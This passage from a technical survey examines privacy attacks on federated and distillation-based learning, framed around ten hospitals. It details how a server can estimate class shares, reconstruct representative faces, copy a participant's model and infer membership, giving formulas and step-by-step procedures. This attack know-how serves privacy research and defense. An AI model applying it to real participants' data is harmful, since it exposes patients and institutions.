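The network's layout can also work as a defense. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) proves that cooperating participants cannot reconstruct exact values in certain network shapes, but it also reports that making a network's shortest loop longer means its members need more rounds to reach agreement.

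## Reconstructing private information from shared outputs

A server that receives only predictions has a record of how a private model responds to public images. Researchers have used such records to estimate how many examples of each class a participant holds, generate a typical private image of a class, and build a working copy of the participant's model. The attacks on shared weights do not apply because the server has no gradient to divide or match.

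### Why outputs on public data carry private information

Training on private data changes how a network responds to every input, including inputs unrelated to the task. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) separated this effect from ordinary learning by using random labels. They scattered points in a plane, gave each point one of three labels, and trained a network until it had memorized them all. They then trained a second network on the first one's probabilities for 60 percent of the points. On the other 40 percent, the second network got about half of the labels right, while a network trained on the plain labels got about 30 percent, which is no better than guessing. Since the labels were random, the second network's higher accuracy can only have come from what the first network had memorized.

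The researchers also trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113. When the second network was trained on enough of the first network's probabilities, it recovered every memorized answer that the researchers had held back from it. At a softmax temperature of 10, the second network copied the first, including its memorized answers. At 0.1, the probabilities were almost plain labels, and the result no longer depended on the first network. A participant that sends raw logits therefore reveals more than one that sends sharpened probabilities. The sharpening in DS-FL does not protect participants from the server, because the server sharpens the predictions after receiving them.

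In these experiments, the second network trained on inputs that the first had also trained on, whereas a hospital's public images are not part of its private data. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) used inputs unrelated to the private data. Twenty participants trained on private images and sent the server only their logits on random inputs, such as noise. The server trained a shared model to match these logits. On handwritten digits, the shared model reached 96.83 percent accuracy, compared with 97.34 percent for federated averaging, although the server never received a picture of a digit or the weights of a trained model. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it reached 56.31 percent, about 10 points below federated averaging.

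The method relies on all participants starting each round from the same model, and Fenoglio and colleagues state that it gives no privacy guarantee. A hospital's outputs can still leak private information even when the public images are harmless. The size of the messages limits this leakage somewhat, since a hospital sends fewer than half as many logits over all 100 rounds as its model has parameters.

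### Estimating how many examples of each class a participant holds

A classifier that is unsure about an image tends to favor the classes that were common in its training data. Shi and colleagues trained a network on photographs that overrepresented cats and trucks, then gave it 500 pictures of horses. On average it assigned a probability of 0.57 to "horse", 0.22 to "cat" and 0.07 to "truck".

To turn this bias into an estimate, the server only has to average. It picks a set $D$ of public images with equal numbers from each class, and takes the logits $z(x)$ that the participant sends for them:

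$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{softmax}(z(x))$$

Suppose there are three classes and one public image of each. The participant's probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the first image, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the second and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for the third. They average to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the server estimates that 60 percent of the private examples belong to class 1. An unbiased model would have averaged one-third for each class because the public images were evenly split.

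The estimate depends entirely on the model's uncertain or wrong predictions. In the example, the model misclassified two of the three images as class 1. If it had classified every public image correctly and with full confidence, its predictions would average one-third for each class whatever it had trained on, and the server would learn nothing about the training data. A hospital that holds only two of the ten classes will assign almost every public image to one of those two, so the server can tell which eight are missing. The formula works in experiments, but nothing guarantees that the average equals the true shares.

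Shi and colleagues tested it on ten participants with CIFAR-10 data and averaged the estimates over ten rounds. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the estimated and true class shares, and the server's largest error for any one class.

| Data across participants | Error measure | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | Divergence | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
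| Nearly even | Largest error | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Moderately uneven | Divergence | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Moderately uneven | Largest error | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Very uneven | Divergence | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| Very uneven | Largest error | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The random guess is a weak baseline when the data are split almost evenly among the classes. Guessing 10 percent for every class would give a divergence of roughly 0.05, so the attack's 0.01 or 0.02 is a modest gain. With very uneven data, an even guess would be far off, and the attack is much more informative. Even when the estimated shares were wrong, they usually ranked the classes correctly by size. The attack also beat random guessing on two other image collections and on shopping records. Its worst result was a divergence of 0.64 for FedMD on very uneven shopping records, against 2.11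 for the random guess. Shi and colleagues released their code, and the journal's artifact reviewers reproduced the results.

FedMD leaked somewhat less than the other two protocols because its participants first train on the labeled public data, which reduces overfitting to their private data. This advantage mostly disappeared when the public images came from a different collection. The ten hospitals would not have this advantage because their public images have no labels.

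The attack worked about equally well in every round, so ending the training early would not prevent it. Using 10,000 public images instead of 5,000 lowered the divergence from 0.10 to 0.07, and making six passes over the private data per round instead of two lowered it from 0.15 to 0.09. When one participant trained with DP-SGD, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise to the gradients, the divergence rose only from 0.03 to 0.10, even at a noise level that cut accuracy from 59 to 21 percent. DP-SGD hides individual records, but the attack estimates class shares, which are a property of all the records together.

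Sharing weights does not hide the class shares either. Shi and colleagues cite an attack on weight-sharing whose estimates had a divergence of 0.01 from the true shares on CIFAR-10, against 0.02 for their own attack on FedMD. Both estimates are nearly exact, but the two experiments differ too much to rank the attacks. *Whispers of Data* (2025) also infers class shares from shared weights, by simulating participants with known shares and comparing how well their models learn each class.

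A hospital's class shares amount to its case mix, which can reveal a specialty or a local outbreak but little about any one patient. For a hospital with 3,000 images, an error of 3 percentage points is 90 images. Shi and colleagues also use the estimates to find participants with similar data, whose models can serve as a comparison in attacks on individual records.

### Drawing a typical private image from paired predictions

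In *Breaching FedMD*, Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) went further and recovered pictures. They attacked face recognition, where each class is a person, so a typical image of a class is a portrait. The attacking server follows the protocol and never sees a participant's weights.

The public data in these experiments combined ordinary photos of people who were not targets with altered or less sensitive photos that included the targets. The public photos of the targets showed them wearing masks in the LFW collection, when young in LAG, and blurred in FaceScrub. The private data were the unmasked, adult or sharp photos of 200 targets.

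The attack relies on a gap in confidence. A participant's model has trained on the private photos and classifies them with high confidence. A model that the server trains on public data alone is much less sure of them. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It trains its own model on the public data.
2. For each ordinary public photo, it pairs its own model's probabilities with those that the participant sent.
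3. It trains an inversion network that takes such a pair and reproduces the photo.
4. It works out what the pair would look like for a private photo of target person $j$.
5. It feeds this invented pair to the inversion network, which returns a face.

For step 4, let $p^k$ be the participant's probabilities and $p^0$ the server's. Takahashi and colleagues choose the pair that maximizes

$$Q = p^k_j + p^0_j + \alpha H(p^0)$$

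where $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are spread evenly. The best $p^k$ puts all its probability on person $j$. The best $p^0$ gives person $j$ the probability $e^{1/\alpha}/(J - 1 + e^{1/\alpha})$, where $J$ is the number of people, and divides the rest equally. With the paper's $\alpha = 5$ and 1,000 people, that is 0.00122 for the target and 0.00100 for everyone else. The invented pair thus describes a photo that the participant's model recognizes with certainty and the server's model hardly at all.

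The server never receives the participant's output on a private photo, so it has to infer the target's face from the participant's outputs on photos of other people. If a stranger's photo raises the participant's score for person $j$, the stranger presumably shares some of that person's features, and the inversion network can learn which features go with a high score.

When the public data had labels, Takahashi and colleagues also trained image-translation networks to remove the masks, age the faces or sharpen the blurred images in the altered photos, and penalized reconstructions that strayed too far from the translated photos. With ten participants, the server gets ten candidate faces for each target. It keeps one that is clean and unlike the others, since only the participant who holds the person's photos should produce a distinctive face.

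An attack counted as successful if the result resembled the target's average private photo more than anyone else's, and more than any average public photo. The table gives the percentage of targets for whom the attack succeeded. FedGEMS is a variant of FedMD with a larger model on the server.

| Protocol | Participants | FaceScrub | LAG | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | 1 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 99.5 |
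| FedMD | 10 | 74.5 | 63.5 | 79.0 |
| DS-FL | 1 | 91.5 | 71.0 | 99.5 |
| DS-FL | 10 | 62.5 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| FedGEMS | 1 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 91.0 |
| FedGEMS | 10 | 20.0 | 26.5 | 71.5 |

An earlier inversion method, which does not use the server's half of the pair, succeeded for at most 10 percent of targets against FedMD with ten participants. DS-FL is the protocol closest to the hospitals' arrangement because its public images have no labels. With ten participants, it protected two of the three collections much better than FedMD did.

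These success rates are less alarming than they sound. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack produces a representative image of each class and cannot reproduce an exact private photo. The altered photos of the targets also contributed much to the attack's success. On LFW, the translation network's unmasked versions of the public photos had a structural similarity of 0.92 to the private photos, while the FedMD reconstructions reached 0.48. On all three collections, the server would have had a closer likeness by using the translated photos directly. The logits did contribute something, since the attack still succeeded for 65.5 to 76.5 percent of FedMD targets without the penalty that pulls reconstructions toward the translated photos. But the participants' models had trained on the altered photos in that test too.

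Face recognition is also the task where a class representative does the most harm. In the hospital example, a class is a diagnosis that many patients share, and a typical image may resemble a textbook illustration. The risk rises if a class contains only one patient's images, or if the hospitals train a model to recognize individuals. All the experiments used a very small network, with one convolutional and one linear layer, so they do not show how well the attack would work against ResNet-18.

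### Comparing the attack with gradient inversion

A server that holds a model's weights can compute its logits on any public image, so sharing weights must reveal at least as much as sharing outputs from the same model. How much more an attacker can extract in practice is an open question.

Takahashi and colleagues measured this on the same faces. They trained the same small network with federated averaging and ten participants. They then ran a gradient inversion attack that searched for one image per class, and scored it by the same criterion.

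| Attack, ten participants | FaceScrub | LAG | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion on federated averaging | 95.0 | 98.5 | 85.5 |
| Paired logits on FedMD, no translated photos | 70.0 | 65.5 | 76.5 |
| Paired logits on FedMD, strong pull toward translated photos | 65.5 | 2.0 | 100.0 |

The top two rows give the fairest comparison because neither attack used translated photos. The gradient attack did better on all three collections, by 9 to 33 points. The logit attack did better only on LFW, when the server relied heavily on its translated photos, which were unusually good there. Relying heavily on them ruined the attack on LAG, where the translated faces were often too young or too old.

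The comparison has two weaknesses. The gradient attacker had to know how many people each participant's data contained. The network was also small and had no normalization layers, which makes gradient inversion easier than on the modern image networks that resisted it in Valadi and colleagues' tests. The privacy gap between sharing weights and sharing outputs could therefore be smaller for the hospitals' ResNet-18, because both attacks might fail.

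Takahashi and colleagues also offer a proof that gradients carry more information than outputs. The features from which the last layer computes the output can be recovered from that layer's gradient, so the output cannot contain more information about the input than the gradient does. The proof is correct, but it compares the gradient and the output for the same private image. In FedMD, the server receives outputs only for public images, so the proof does not show how much FedMD reveals.

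### Copying the participant's model

*Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies an honest-but-curious server that tries to copy a participant's model. The server does not know the model's architecture or the private data, and cannot choose the public images. It stores the logits that the participant sends each round and uses ordinary distillation to train a copy to match them.

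Their attack, AdaMSA, combines several rounds into one target. If $p^t$ is the participant's logit vector for a public image in round $t$, the target after round $T$ is

$$\hat{p}^{\,T} = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} \frac{t}{Z}\,p^t, \qquad Z = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t$$

Later rounds get more weight because early models are poorly trained. With $T = 30$ and $T_0 = 3$, the server uses rounds 27 to 30, so $Z$ is 114 and the weights are 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26, which is almost a plain average. The server needs logits for the same images in each of these rounds. It would have them for the ten hospitals, which use the same 5,000 images throughout, but often not under FedMD's original design, which draws a new subset each round.

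The tests used ten participants and three pairings of private and public data. One pairing used handwritten digits for both, from the EMNIST and MNIST collections. The other two paired private photographs of house numbers with unrelated public photographs from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. For comparison, Wan and colleagues also ran the attack with public images from the same collection as the private ones. The table shows accuracy in percent on the participant's kind of data.

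| Private data | Public data | Participant's model | Copy from the last round | Copy from four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Same collection | 83.4 | 80.1 | 83.8 |
| Digits | Other digits | 83.0 | 79.4 | 82.7 |
| House numbers | Same collection | 71.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 53.6 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 51.1 | 51.2 | 53.5 |

The copy was about as accurate as the original every time, and sometimes slightly better, which can happen when a network trains on another's softened outputs. Most of the success came from plain distillation. Four rounds instead of one added about 1.5 to 4 points, with a spread of about one point between runs, and a fifth round added nothing more. The copy also stayed about as accurate as the original when the classes were unevenly split among participants (64.0 percent for both in the most uneven case) and when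 the participant used AlexNet, a larger and older image network.

Unrelated public images protected the participant only by making its model less accurate. On house numbers, they lowered the model's accuracy from 71 percent to between 51 and 54 percent, and the copy's accuracy fell with it. Wan and colleagues also propose a defense called FedLP that perturbs the logits before a participant sends them.

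Equal accuracy is limited evidence of theft, because two models can both be right 71 percent of the time and still disagree on many images. Wan and colleagues measured only accuracy. In output-sharing, all participants also train toward the same averaged logits, which the server holds by design, so the server could distill a model from that average without spying on anyone. In the main tests, where every participant had the same mix of data, such a model might do nearly as well as the copy. The experiments do not separate what the copy learned about one participant from what it learned about the group.

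Wan and colleagues also derive a bound, which they present as a bound on the privacy risk. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the public images comes from the same source as the private data and the rest comes from elsewhere. For any model $h$, the error rates on the public mixture and on the private data satisfy

$$|\epsilon_{\text{mix}}(h) - \epsilon_{\text{priv}}(h)| \le (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda\right)$$

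$d$ measures how different the two sources are, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single model achieves on both. If $\alpha = 0.5$, $d = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the two error rates differ by at most 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.2, so a copy that is wrong on 10 percent of the public mixture is wrong on at most 30 percent of the private data.

The inequality supports the reasonable expectation that a copy trained on public images transfers better when those images resemble the private ones. It does not limit what the logits reveal, because they do not appear in it and it would hold equally for a model trained without them. Nor does it indicate how well the server can match the participant on the public images. When the public images are unrelated to the private ones, the right-hand side can be so large that the bound is uninformative. This is not evidence of safety, since the copies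 matched the participant's accuracy in that case too.

Like any distilled model, a copy made from a client's logits contains nothing about the private data beyond what the logits carried, and making one is not the same as recovering a private record. Under weight-sharing, the server receives the real model every round and doesn't need to copy it. The copy matters mainly if the model itself is valuable or if the server uses it for further attacks, since the server can run it on any image and inspect its internals.

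The copy would be more dangerous if its weights also approximated the participant's. Fenoglio and colleagues prove that, when participants start from a common model and stay close to it, distilling their outputs can recover the average of their weight updates, except in directions that do not affect the outputs on the chosen inputs. Applied to a single participant, the same method would recover that participant's own update, which an attacker could then try to invert. They did not test this as an attack, and it would recover only a small part of a large model's update. A hospital's 50,000 logits per round can determine at most 50,000 of the 11.2 million directions in which its weights can move, or less than half a percent. The risk is greater for small models, or when a participant trains only a small final part of a frozen network. If the hospitals keep separate models, as in FedMD, the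 method has no common starting point, because the server does not know the weights from which each model starts a round.

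## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Reconstructing a private scan from what a hospital sends is hard when the network is a modern image model. Membership inference is easier because the attacker already has the scan and its correct label and only has to find out whether the hospital trained on it.

### The likelihood-ratio test

A network tends to be more confident about records it trained on than about others, so the simplest attacks flag a record as a member when the model's loss on it is low. These attacks also flag easy records that were not in the training data, because any competent model is confident about them.

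LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, corrects for difficulty by using reference models, which resemble the target model. In its full form, the attacker trains some reference models with the record and some without it, then computes how much better the first group explains the target's behavior than the second. A cheaper form needs only models that never saw the record:

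1. Take the probability $p$ that a model gives to the record's correct class, and scale it: $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
2. Compute $\phi$ for every reference model and fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$ to the scores.
3. Compute $\phi$ for the target model and find where it falls on that curve:

$$\lambda = 1 - \Pr[Z > \phi_{\text{target}}], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})$$

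A value of $\lambda$ near 1 suggests that the record was in the training data. The scaling spreads out confident predictions, whose probabilities all lie just below 1. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 become scaled scores of 4.6 and 6.9.

Suppose the reference models' scores for a difficult scan average 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The hospital's model gives the correct class a probability of 0.985, so its score is 4.18. That is 2.7 standard deviations above the average, and $\lambda$ is 0.997. If the scan were easy and the reference models averaged 4.0, the same probability would give a $\lambda$ of 0.59, which is little evidence that the scan was in the training data.

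### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an attacker has scans from 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in a hospital's training data. One of the attacks Shi and colleagues ran against DS-FL had a balanced accuracy of 82 percent, the average of its success rates on members and non-members. It identified 35.76 percent of members when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members, and 19.42 percent when it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent. The first row of the table assumes the attack is right 82 percent of the time on both groups.

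| Threshold | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% right on both groups | 82 | 1,782 | 4% |
| 1% false positives | 36 | 99 | 27% |
| 0.1% false positives | 19 | 10 | 66% |

The last threshold gives the attacker a short, mostly correct list of names, which does more harm to the people on it than the long, mostly wrong list from the first threshold. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) likewise argues that an attack with good average performance can be unsuitable for auditing if most of the records it identifies as training data were not in the training set. Its own attack raises the true-positive rate by over 25 percent at low false-positive rates. Attacks are still improving, so a measured rate is a minimum estimate of the leak.

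Many papers also report the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so, like accuracy, it can hide a small group of very exposed records.

A 2025 test by the US standards agency NIST shows that the attack that scores best on one measure may not be the best on another. Four participants trained models to predict the seed color of soybeans from 125,767 gene variants, and the attackers could query each participant's model. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that scored highest on the unprotected models. That attack correctly assigned 53 percent of 73 test records to a participant or to none, where random assignment gets about 26 percent. On the one participant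 whose full membership was known, it found 6 of 13 members with at most one false alarm among 103 non-members, while a simple test of the model's loss found 12. Thirteen members are too few for precise rates, and training for 100 passes on so few plants encourages memorization.

### What weights and repeated updates add

A server that receives a hospital's weights can run the model on the target scan any number of times without the hospital knowing. It can also compute the gradient the scan would produce and compare it with the hospital's update. It receives new weights every round.

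Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr published the first analysis of these attacks on federated learning in 2019. Their attacker used the gradients, intermediate activations and loss that a record produces. Shi and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack was 92.1 percent accurate when run by the server and 76.3 percent accurate when run by another participant. In an active version, the attacker changes the weights to raise the loss on the target record. Training by a participant that holds the record pushes the loss back down, while training by other participants has no particular tendency to do so.

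Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, a different team from the one that inverted gradients in 2019, use the other participants as reference models. In round $t$, the server computes the cosine similarity between each participant's update $I^t_k$ and the gradient on the target record:

$$M^t_k = \frac{\langle I^t_k,\; \nabla \ell(w_t; x, y)\rangle}{\|I^t_k\|\;\|\nabla \ell(w_t; x, y)\|}$$

The test fits a Gaussian to the other participants' gradient similarities, finds where the target participant's similarity falls on that curve, and averages the result over all rounds. The same procedure works with the loss on the record instead of gradient similarity.

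The experiments, which used CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ten participants and 300 rounds, show separately what each kind of information adds. The table gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, where random guessing would score 0.1 percent.

| What the server measures | One snapshot | Series of rounds | Series, compared with other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the record | 0.4% | 16.8% | 57.4% |
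| Gradient similarity | 5.5% | 44.0% | 68.7% |

Most of the success comes from repetition and comparison. The loss on a record depends only on the model's prediction for it, so the result in the top row requires only that prediction in every round, not the weights. Access to gradients raised the final figure by 11 points.

Repeating the test over many rounds helps because weak evidence accumulates. For a non-member, each round's result is roughly a random number between 0 and 1, so the average over 300 independent rounds would be about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.017. If membership shifts the measurement by only half a standard deviation per round, which is hard to detect in a single round, the average for a member is about 0.64, eight standard deviations above the non-member average. Real rounds are correlated, so the actual gain is smaller.

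The method assumes that no other participant holds the record. As a safeguard, the server discards any of the other participants whose value is more than three standard deviations above that group's mean. With ten participants this never happens, because the highest of nine values can be at most 2.83 standard deviations above their mean. If a patient was scanned at two hospitals, the second hospital's update would stay in the comparison and make the first hospital's look less unusual.

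The attack's true-positive rate on ResNet-18 rose from 68.7 percent when classes were split evenly among participants to 98.9 percent when they were split very unevenly. One reason, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that an attacker can do well by looking at the label alone if a participant holds a single class. Part of the 98.9 percent therefore reflects the participant's class mix, which the server can also estimate in other ways. The attack also improved with more participants and with more passes over the local data per round.

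Their most relevant test for hospitals used DermNet, a collection of photographs of skin diseases. With ResNet-18, the loss version of the attack found 35.6 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Tracking the loss over the rounds without comparing participants found 32.2 percent, so the comparison added little on this dataset.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, ran FedMIA's gradient version on the same dataset and network, also with ten participants. The attack found only 12.4 percent of members at 0.1 percent false positives, against 68.7 percent in the original paper. They trained for 100 rounds instead of 300, with one local pass per round, but neither paper isolates the cause of the gap. The attack was still the best of seven at that false-positive rate. SeqMIA, which also follows the model over the rounds, had a higher AUC (0.89 against 0.82)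 but found only 10.6 percent of members. With moderately uneven data, the gradient version found 76 percent.

Participants usually see only the average of everyone's weights. When Bai and colleagues aimed the attacks at the averaged model of a group of participants, the gradient version fell from 12.4 to 1.5 percent, but a simpler attack that tracks the loss over the rounds still reached 13.3 percent. Averaging hides whose update matches a record, but the shared model can still fit training records better than other records. In a ring, hospital 2 sees hospital 1's weights but can compare them only with its own model and hospital 3's, and two models are too few to fit a reliable curve.

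Participants who send crafted updates to the server can infer membership more accurately than those who only observe. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) tests such an attack on Texas100, a dataset of hospital stays, with federated averaging. It reports an average accuracy of 0.90 for the new attack, 0.83 for one that raises the loss on the target record, and 0.64 for passive observation. These averages do not show how many patients an attacker could confidently identify as being in the training data.

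### One gradient from a language model

Language models usually converge within a few rounds when an organization fine-tunes them, which leaves less of a series to follow. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, therefore use a single round. Their attack, ProjRes, relies on the fact that the gradient of a linear layer is a combination of the layer's inputs:

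1. The server runs the candidate text through the model up to the first trainable layer and records the resulting embedding.
2. It projects that embedding onto the space that the participant's gradient spans.
3. It measures what is left over. If the text was in the batch, the remainder is close to zero.

The ProjRes attack was tested on models from BERT-Base to Qwen2.5-14B and four text collections, with batches of 16 texts. Its AUC was 1.0 on two collections for every model, between 0.88 and 0.94 on the third, and between 0.73 and 0.87 on IMDB film reviews, which are much longer. The best earlier attack for each model and collection scored between 0.54 and 0.75. ProjRes does not depend on overfitting, so it worked as well after one epoch as after 400.

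The result is exact only when the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding has dimensions and no more tokens than the layer has neurons. In tests on Qwen2.5-14B, the attack was perfect for batches of up to 64. At a batch size of 1,024, its AUC was 0.96 with a LoRA module and 0.64 with one type of adapter. Both modules had 2,560 neurons, far more than the ranks of 1 to 64 typical of LoRA, and smaller trainable modules leaked less. The researchers also assumed that each participant sends the gradient of one batch. A hospital that fine-tunes a narrow adapter over many local steps would be harder to attack this way.

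### Adding the record to the public images

Under output-sharing, the server has predictions for the public images but not for the target scan. Shi and colleagues have the server add the scan to the public images, so each participant also returns a prediction for it. The server then needs only reference models to compare that prediction with, and Shi and colleagues propose two ways to get them.

In the first, Co-op LiRA, the server estimates each participant's class shares and uses the other participants whose shares are close to the target's. This requires no extra training but fails if few participants have similar data. On CIFAR-10, with classes split almost evenly among ten participants, it found 20 to 22 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate under all three protocols.

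In the second attack, distillation-based LiRA, the server trains 32 reference models on the target participant's own answers. Each model uses a random 80 percent of the public images, always excluding the scan under test. These models behave like the participant's model on most inputs but lack some of its extra confidence on its own training records, and the server uses this gap to identify members. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate in the first round.

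| Private and public images | Data across participants | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both CIFAR-10 | Nearly even | 20.9% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| Both CIFAR-10 | Moderately uneven | 17.6% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| Both CIFAR-10 | Very uneven | 9.7% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, public CIFAR-100 | Nearly even | 11.2% | 34.6% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10, public CIFAR-100 | Very uneven | 7.8% | 11.3% | 5.6% |

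Uneven data weakened this attack but strengthened FedMIA. A model trained mostly on cats is very confident about all cats, including those it never saw, so its confidence is less useful for telling whether a particular cat was in its training data.

As with the class shares, FedMD leaked less because it first trains on labeled public images, which the ten hospitals do not have. In this attack those images include the records under test, so the model has already trained on members and non-members alike. Cronus participants send probabilities instead of raw logits, which gives the server slightly worse copies.

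The 35.8 percent figure comes from the first round, just after each participant had trained on its own data for 20 passes. The distillation-based attack weakened over later rounds and then leveled off, while Co-op LiRA stayed about as strong throughout. Task difficulty also mattered a great deal. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures, the distillation-based attack found only 1 to 3 percent of members, barely better than guessing.

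Both attacks need the participant's prediction on one of its own training records. A hospital can compare the public images with its private ones and withhold its predictions for any matches. Shi and colleagues tested Co-op LiRA against this defense by having the server distill a copy of the hospital's model from its other predictions and use the copy's prediction in place of the missing one. The true-positive rate fell from about 22 percent to 4.5 percent. When the server instead asked for predictions on versions of the scan with slight random noise added, the rate was 4.2 percent. The researchers expect more advanced methods to do better.

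If a hospital refuses only when a scan matches one in its training data, the server can infer from a refusal that the hospital has that scan. The hospitals could avoid this by agreeing on the 5,000 public images before training and rejecting any later additions, as long as none of the 5,000 is also a private training image. The server would then get no direct answers about private scans.

Earlier attacks on output-sharing required more data or access. *GradDiff* (Wang, Wu and Guan, 2024) compares gradients, and in its active version the attacker also modifies the target model. According to Shi and colleagues, that attack needs data resembling the target participant's, which a server rarely has when the participants' data differ. They also cite FD-Leaks, an attack run by a participant instead of the server, which reached up to 75 percent balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100.

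### What a distilled model still reveals

A small model distilled from a hospital's large model can reveal whether a scan was in the large model's training data, even if the hospital never lets outsiders query the large model on that scan and leaves private scans out of the distillation data. The small model learns from the large model's outputs on other inputs, and those outputs depend on everything the large model trained on. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski and colleagues showed that distillation alone gives limited protection, especially when the two models train on similar data.

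In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues split a set of 11,000 instructions and answers in half and checked that the halves shared no records or near-copies. They fine-tuned a large language model on one half and used the other half to distill it into smaller models. They then ran seven membership attacks on the smaller models to look for records from the half that only the large model had been trained on.

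The AUC of one attack ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method, which suggests a substantial leak. But averaged over the seven attacks, the true-positive rate at 1 percent false positives was only about 1.6 percent for the GPT-2 students, compared with 18 percent for the large GPT-2 model. For the OPT family, it was about 1.8 percent for the students and 37 percent for the large model. Distillation removed most of the leak that would let an attacker identify individuals with confidence, though some distillation methods and attacks leaked more than these averages.

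Students also reproduced, word for word, 11 percent of the training samples their teachers had memorized. Smaller students leaked less but were less accurate. Students leaked more when they generated part of their own training data. The two halves came from the same collection, which favors the attacker. Hospitals that distill on public images from another source would probably leak less.

The refusal experiment by Shi and colleagues gives a comparable figure for images. The server built its copy without the hospital's answer about the scan, so the copy is in effect a distilled model whose training data exclude the record. The 4.5 percent that remained is therefore a rough estimate of what an observer could learn from such a model on CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 1 percent, and a direct answer gave 22 percent.

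### Why separate results cannot be ranked

Putting the strongest figures side by side suggests comparisons that the experiments cannot support.

| Source | What the attacker sees | Data | True positives (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | All updates, 300 rounds | CIFAR-100 | 68.7% (0.1%) |
| Bai and colleagues, same attack | All updates, 100 rounds | CIFAR-100 | 12.4% (0.1%) |
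| Shi and colleagues | Logits, including for the record, one round | CIFAR-10 | 19.4% (0.1%), 35.8% (1%) |
| Shi and colleagues | Logits, but none for the record | CIFAR-10 | 4.5% (1%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distilled language model | Instructions | 1.6 to 1.8% (1%) |

Going by the first and third rows, weight-sharing leaks more than three times as much as output-sharing, but going by the second and third, it leaks less. The first two rows differ by a factor of more than five, even though they describe the same attack on the same network and dataset. A difference of that size between two papers on different protocols could therefore come entirely from the training recipe.

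Several conditions that affect the attack's success vary at once. CIFAR-100 has fewer examples per class than CIFAR-10, which makes memorization more likely, and more rounds give the attacker more evidence. Success also depends on the choice of non-members. Bai and colleagues distinguish records that no participant holds from records that belong to other participants. In ordinary federated averaging, other participants' records are harder to tell from members because the shared model has trained on them as well.

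Sharing weights does not necessarily leak more than sharing outputs. A model's weights reveal at least as much as its outputs, but the two protocols produce different models. Under federated averaging, a hospital starts each round from a model that has learned from all participants, while under FedMD or DS-FL it keeps its own model, which may memorize its few thousand images more heavily.

Shao and colleagues surveyed methods that share models, synthetic data or knowledge such as predictions, and compared representative ones in the same study on accuracy, traffic, and resistance to model inversion and membership inference. They note that sharing knowledge protects the local model from white-box attacks, and that synthetic examples reveal more as they retain more of the original data. The experiments date from 2023, before FedMIA and the two attacks on public datasets, so they don't show how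 the methods compare under the strongest current attacks.

A fair test for the ten hospitals would need to hold the following constant:

1. **Data.** Every protocol uses the same images, split among the hospitals in the same way. The non-members have the same class mix as the target hospital's members, so that labels alone give nothing away. Some come from other hospitals and some from none.
2. **Model and rounds.** Every hospital trains ResNet-18 for 100 rounds with the same number of local passes, and the testers save every message.
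3. **Accuracy.** The testers compare the protocols at equal accuracy on new images. If one protocol cannot reach the other's accuracy, they plot leakage against accuracy for both.
4. **Observer.** They test one observer at a time: the server, a neighbor in a ring, or a participant who sees only averages. For output-sharing, they run the test once with a fixed public dataset and once with a server that can add records.
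5. **Attack.** Each observer uses the strongest attacks that its messages allow, over all the rounds. A server with weights also runs the attacks designed for outputs.

The number of test records limits how precisely the test can measure low false-positive rates. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent means one person wrongly identified as a member, so one unusual scan could change the result. With 10,000, it means ten people, which gives a usable though still rough estimate. The testers should also repeat the training with different random seeds and report each hospital separately, because an average over ten hospitals can hide one whose patients are easy to identify.

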